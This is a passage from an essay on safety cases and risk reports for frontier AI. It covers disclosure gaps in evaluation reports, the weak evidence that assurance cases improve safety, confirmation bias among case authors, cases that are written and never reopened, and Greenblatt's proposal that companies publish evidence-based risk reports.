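Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Most companies that were in both editions also lost points, with losses ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, though Mistral was one of the six that didn't submit a report. Measuring the change properly would require comparing the same companies on the questions that didn't change.

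No company adequately disclosed how far its model's training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate it, which matters to anyone who cites a benchmark in an assurance case. A model that has already seen the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems, and a reader of the published results can't rule this out. IBM's record score of 95 measures openness, and many of the other indicators behind it, such as water use and the cost of training, have little to do with safety.

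In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025 and scored each on nine subjects, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on the access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 on how the developer chose and paid them. Only three of the 20 reports had any information on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and most of that information was about people hired to provide a human baseline.

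None of the 20 evaluation reports stated what would make its results obsolete, the same omission that Zietsman found in AI governance files. Most of the other omissions would take some effort to fix, but this one needs only a single sentence, such as "These results apply to version 4.2 and lapse when the supplier replaces it."

These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A rigorous evaluation with a short write-up would score poorly, and a report could earn full marks on the subject of review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and justifying that decision. The sample is also old for such a fast-moving field. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic do state what METR could see, who paid and whether the company had a veto.

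### Gaps in research papers and voluntary reports

Lee and colleagues found three recurring shortcomings in the 112 studies they reviewed. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without showing that the baseline was safe, or without setting a numerical limit. Many didn't say whether their evidence was independent, recent or reproducible, or how it was linked to the claims. At most 10 per cent of the studies connected claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

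Only the last of these has been quantified. The sample also consists of publications rather than working safety cases, and some of them set out general principles of assurance without discussing AI. A paper written to demonstrate a template may leave out a limit that a company would have to include. Still, people who write real cases learn from these papers, so if nine in ten examples stop at deployment, many new cases probably will too.

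Evidence about companies' own practice is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) summarises an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that took part in a voluntary G7 reporting scheme. Most combined numerical measures with expert judgement. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. The summary gives no figure for "few", and the analysis can't detect checks that companies make but don't report. Even so, the result is discouraging, because organisations that volunteer for such a scheme are probably better than average at documenting their work.

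### The evidence that cases improve safety

There is little direct evidence that more complete assurance cases lead to safer systems. Buhl and colleagues, who want AI developers to adopt safety cases, acknowledge this and add that such evidence is hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider the method effective. Their experience is some evidence, but it is biased towards the method because they can't know about the flaws that a case missed.

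Accident records are little help in judging whether safety cases work, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a serious accident happens once in every 1,000 years of running an oil platform, and a safety case halves that rate. A study would need about 46,000 platform-years with safety cases, and as many without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 200 platforms in each group, that would take about 230 years. Industries also adopt safety cases alongside other changes. Offshore, they were one of many changes after Piper Alpha, so nobody could credit a later fall in accidents to them alone.

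Researchers have therefore mostly studied how people use safety cases. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed practice in six British industries. They concluded that healthcare would do better to use safety cases to set out its risks than to show regulators that the risks are acceptable. They also reported criticism that safety cases had sometimes encouraged box-ticking. Their review compares practices, so it can't show how many accidents safety cases prevented. The later NHS figures support their caution about regulation, since fewer than one tool in five had the required documents after more than a decade of legal duty.

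In a 2017 report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They sorted what they found into seven benefits that people claim for assurance cases, with the evidence for and against each. Separating the benefits is sensible because a case can provide one without another. For example, it might help a new engineer understand a design but not persuade a regulator, or persuade the regulator without revealing any faults.

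Researchers can test these narrower benefits without waiting for accidents. They could plant 20 flaws in the documents for an AI system and give the documents to two groups of reviewers, with only one group also getting the written argument. If that group found more of the flaws, the argument would have helped. If it found fewer, a persuasive argument may have made the reviewers less suspicious. The experiment would take weeks and cost little compared with a full safety case.

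A calculated confidence score is no substitute for such a test. In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) found that proponents usually support these techniques with an example that gives a plausible answer, and seldom with a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway then showed that the techniques can also give implausible answers. For example, a method that averaged confidence across ten claims, nine of them certain and one known to be false, would give 90 per cent confidence in a conclusion that needed all ten.

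Researchers could also compare patient safety incidents at the 13 NHS organisations where every tool had both safety cases with incidents at the 16 where no tool had either. But well-run organisations may be better at both writing safety cases and reporting incidents, so the safer group could appear to have more incidents. Tracking the same organisations before and after they wrote their cases would reduce this problem, as long as staff didn't start reporting more incidents at the same time.

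The reviews of Anthropic and Google DeepMind show that a written argument gives outsiders something to correct, but a correction makes a system safer only if someone acts differently because of it.

### Authors who look for confirmation

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to write a case showing that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. Leveson would have them try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

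Anthropic's survey on automated research shows how this can happen without anyone being dishonest. The company followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, so any misunderstanding behind a reassuring answer went uncorrected.

One possible remedy is a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers of frontier AI read one alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and that industry authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, considered the idea and rejected it. This history is a weak argument against using both, because a ministry can have good reasons to keep its safety cases and still learn from an argument for the opposite conclusion. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote counter-cases for much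 the same purpose.

For its dissent reports, OpenAI gives a similar task to a colleague of the training team. This partly answers Leveson, because the person looking for faults no longer has to defend the conclusion. But a dissenter who starts from the finished case will mostly examine the hazards its author thought of. The dissenter would do better to see the system and the raw test results first, write a separate list of hazards, and only then read the argument.

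Independence also depends on whether someone who objects can delay a release. That power gives them a reason to investigate a doubt for another week, whereas someone who can only add an appendix may conclude that the week would be wasted.

### Cases that nobody opens again

Even Tim Kelly, who did much to develop Goal Structuring Notation, complained in 2008 of "safety case shelf-ware", meaning documents that a company writes to get approval and then never opens again. Safety engineers also speak of "paper safety", meaning a case that only confirms decisions already made.

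The surveys support this objection more than the other two. None of the 20 evaluation reports sampled specified when it would go out of date, and few of the research papers linked their claims to monitoring. One NHS body told Oskrochi and colleagues that it reviews older systems only after a serious incident or when somebody develops them further.

A national council of NHS clinical safety officers has defended a relaxed approach to old software, arguing that systems with years of trouble-free use are probably less risky. That may be right on average, but it depends on people noticing trouble when it occurs. A coding error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, which estimates patients' risk of heart disease and stroke, gave wrong results from 2009 to 2016 and affected more than 260,000 people. For most of that time, the tool would have seemed trouble-free.

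Feakins and colleagues answer the objection by starting the case when design begins and updating it until the system is retired. They think the AI literature's focus on deployment has misled readers about what a safety case is. Their example is a paper by Bowen and colleagues. Military engineers keep reassessing equipment for as long as it is in use, but Bowen and colleagues took a 1997 British military standard to require only "a single compelling safety case", after which testing could stop.

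Starting a case early can keep it in use, because engineers then need it for their own work. Suppose the email company's first entry recorded the decision not to give the agent a mail account, and the claims that depend on that decision. If a developer later proposed adding an account to save time, the team would have to open the case to see what else would change. If the case is written a week before launch, the design decisions have already been made, and only the person who signs it needs it.

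A developer that changes its plans every month will spend time revising arguments about versions it never releases, so it should keep the early entries short. Feakins and colleagues draw on established engineering practice rather than on a comparison of early and late cases, so the size of the benefit of starting early is unknown.

Feakins and colleagues also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments based on a company's organisation and training culture suit only systems with limited abilities. They suggest the opposite, because the less anyone understands a powerful model, the more its safety depends on the people running it. A good culture affects whether anyone updates the case when the model behaves unexpectedly, though it can't make a dangerous model harmless.

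An auditor can check the document server's access log to get a rough idea of whether anyone uses a case between audits. If nobody has opened the file since last year's audit, nobody has used the case to make decisions since then.

### Evidence instead of argument

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposes that companies publish a report collecting all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at the company, whichever way it points. The report would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and questions that nobody has enough evidence to answer. It wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

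Ideally, the writers would be outsiders with no financial conflict of interest and the same access as employees. The company could respond before publication and redact some material under a published policy. Other outside experts would check whether the redactions hid important evidence. Such a document would be much more demanding than the risk reports Anthropic writes about its own models.

Greenblatt prefers it for several reasons. Experts disagree widely about the risks of powerful AI, so they need the underlying evidence more than they need one company's interpretation. Companies' safety policies are weak and vague, so compliance with them is uninformative. And a company under pressure to look good would probably carry on even if it couldn't make a good safety case, so its researchers would be writing to justify a decision it had already made.

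The main counterargument, which Greenblatt sets out, concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about a new model will often be sparse, and the company controls much of it. If the company has run only a few inconclusive tests, a safety case based on them would fail, which is a reason to wait. A risk report based on the same tests would contain no compelling evidence of danger, and many readers would take that as permission to go ahead.

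Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, and that they should say openly when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe. A risk report could include a safety case along with criticism of it. But Greenblatt doubts that a failed safety case would be enough to make anyone act. If it wouldn't, emphasising safety cases would mainly produce bad ones, and might discourage employees from looking for signs of danger.

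This is largely a prediction about politics, and the better format depends on who has the power to refuse permission. When a British nuclear operator can't make its case, the regulator can withhold permission. No regulator in California or New York approves frontier models in advance, so outsiders who want a company to stop have to persuade somebody, and a published record of incidents will help them more than a complaint that the safety case was unconvincing.

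Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case already involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is really criticising badly made ones. They describe the method correctly, but Greenblatt is worried about what companies will write when a launch date is near, and describing good practice doesn't remove the pressure of a deadline.

Calling the document a risk report wouldn't remove the problem either. Greenblatt concedes that people could still play down their concerns in one. Anthropic's document with the miscounted survey answer was already called a risk report. Outside authorship and access to raw results would probably prevent more such errors than the choice between the two formats.

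A company deciding on a release will need an argument anyway, because somebody must explain why the evidence is good enough. It can write that argument for the person who signs off on the release, and publish the evidence with it, including results that count against the conclusion.

Greenblatt was open to delaying the full scheme until AI could speed up algorithmic progress by about 50% or do some entry-level technical jobs, as long as companies ran pilots well before then. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. That is a slightly different measure, but it suggests that the first condition is met or close to being met.
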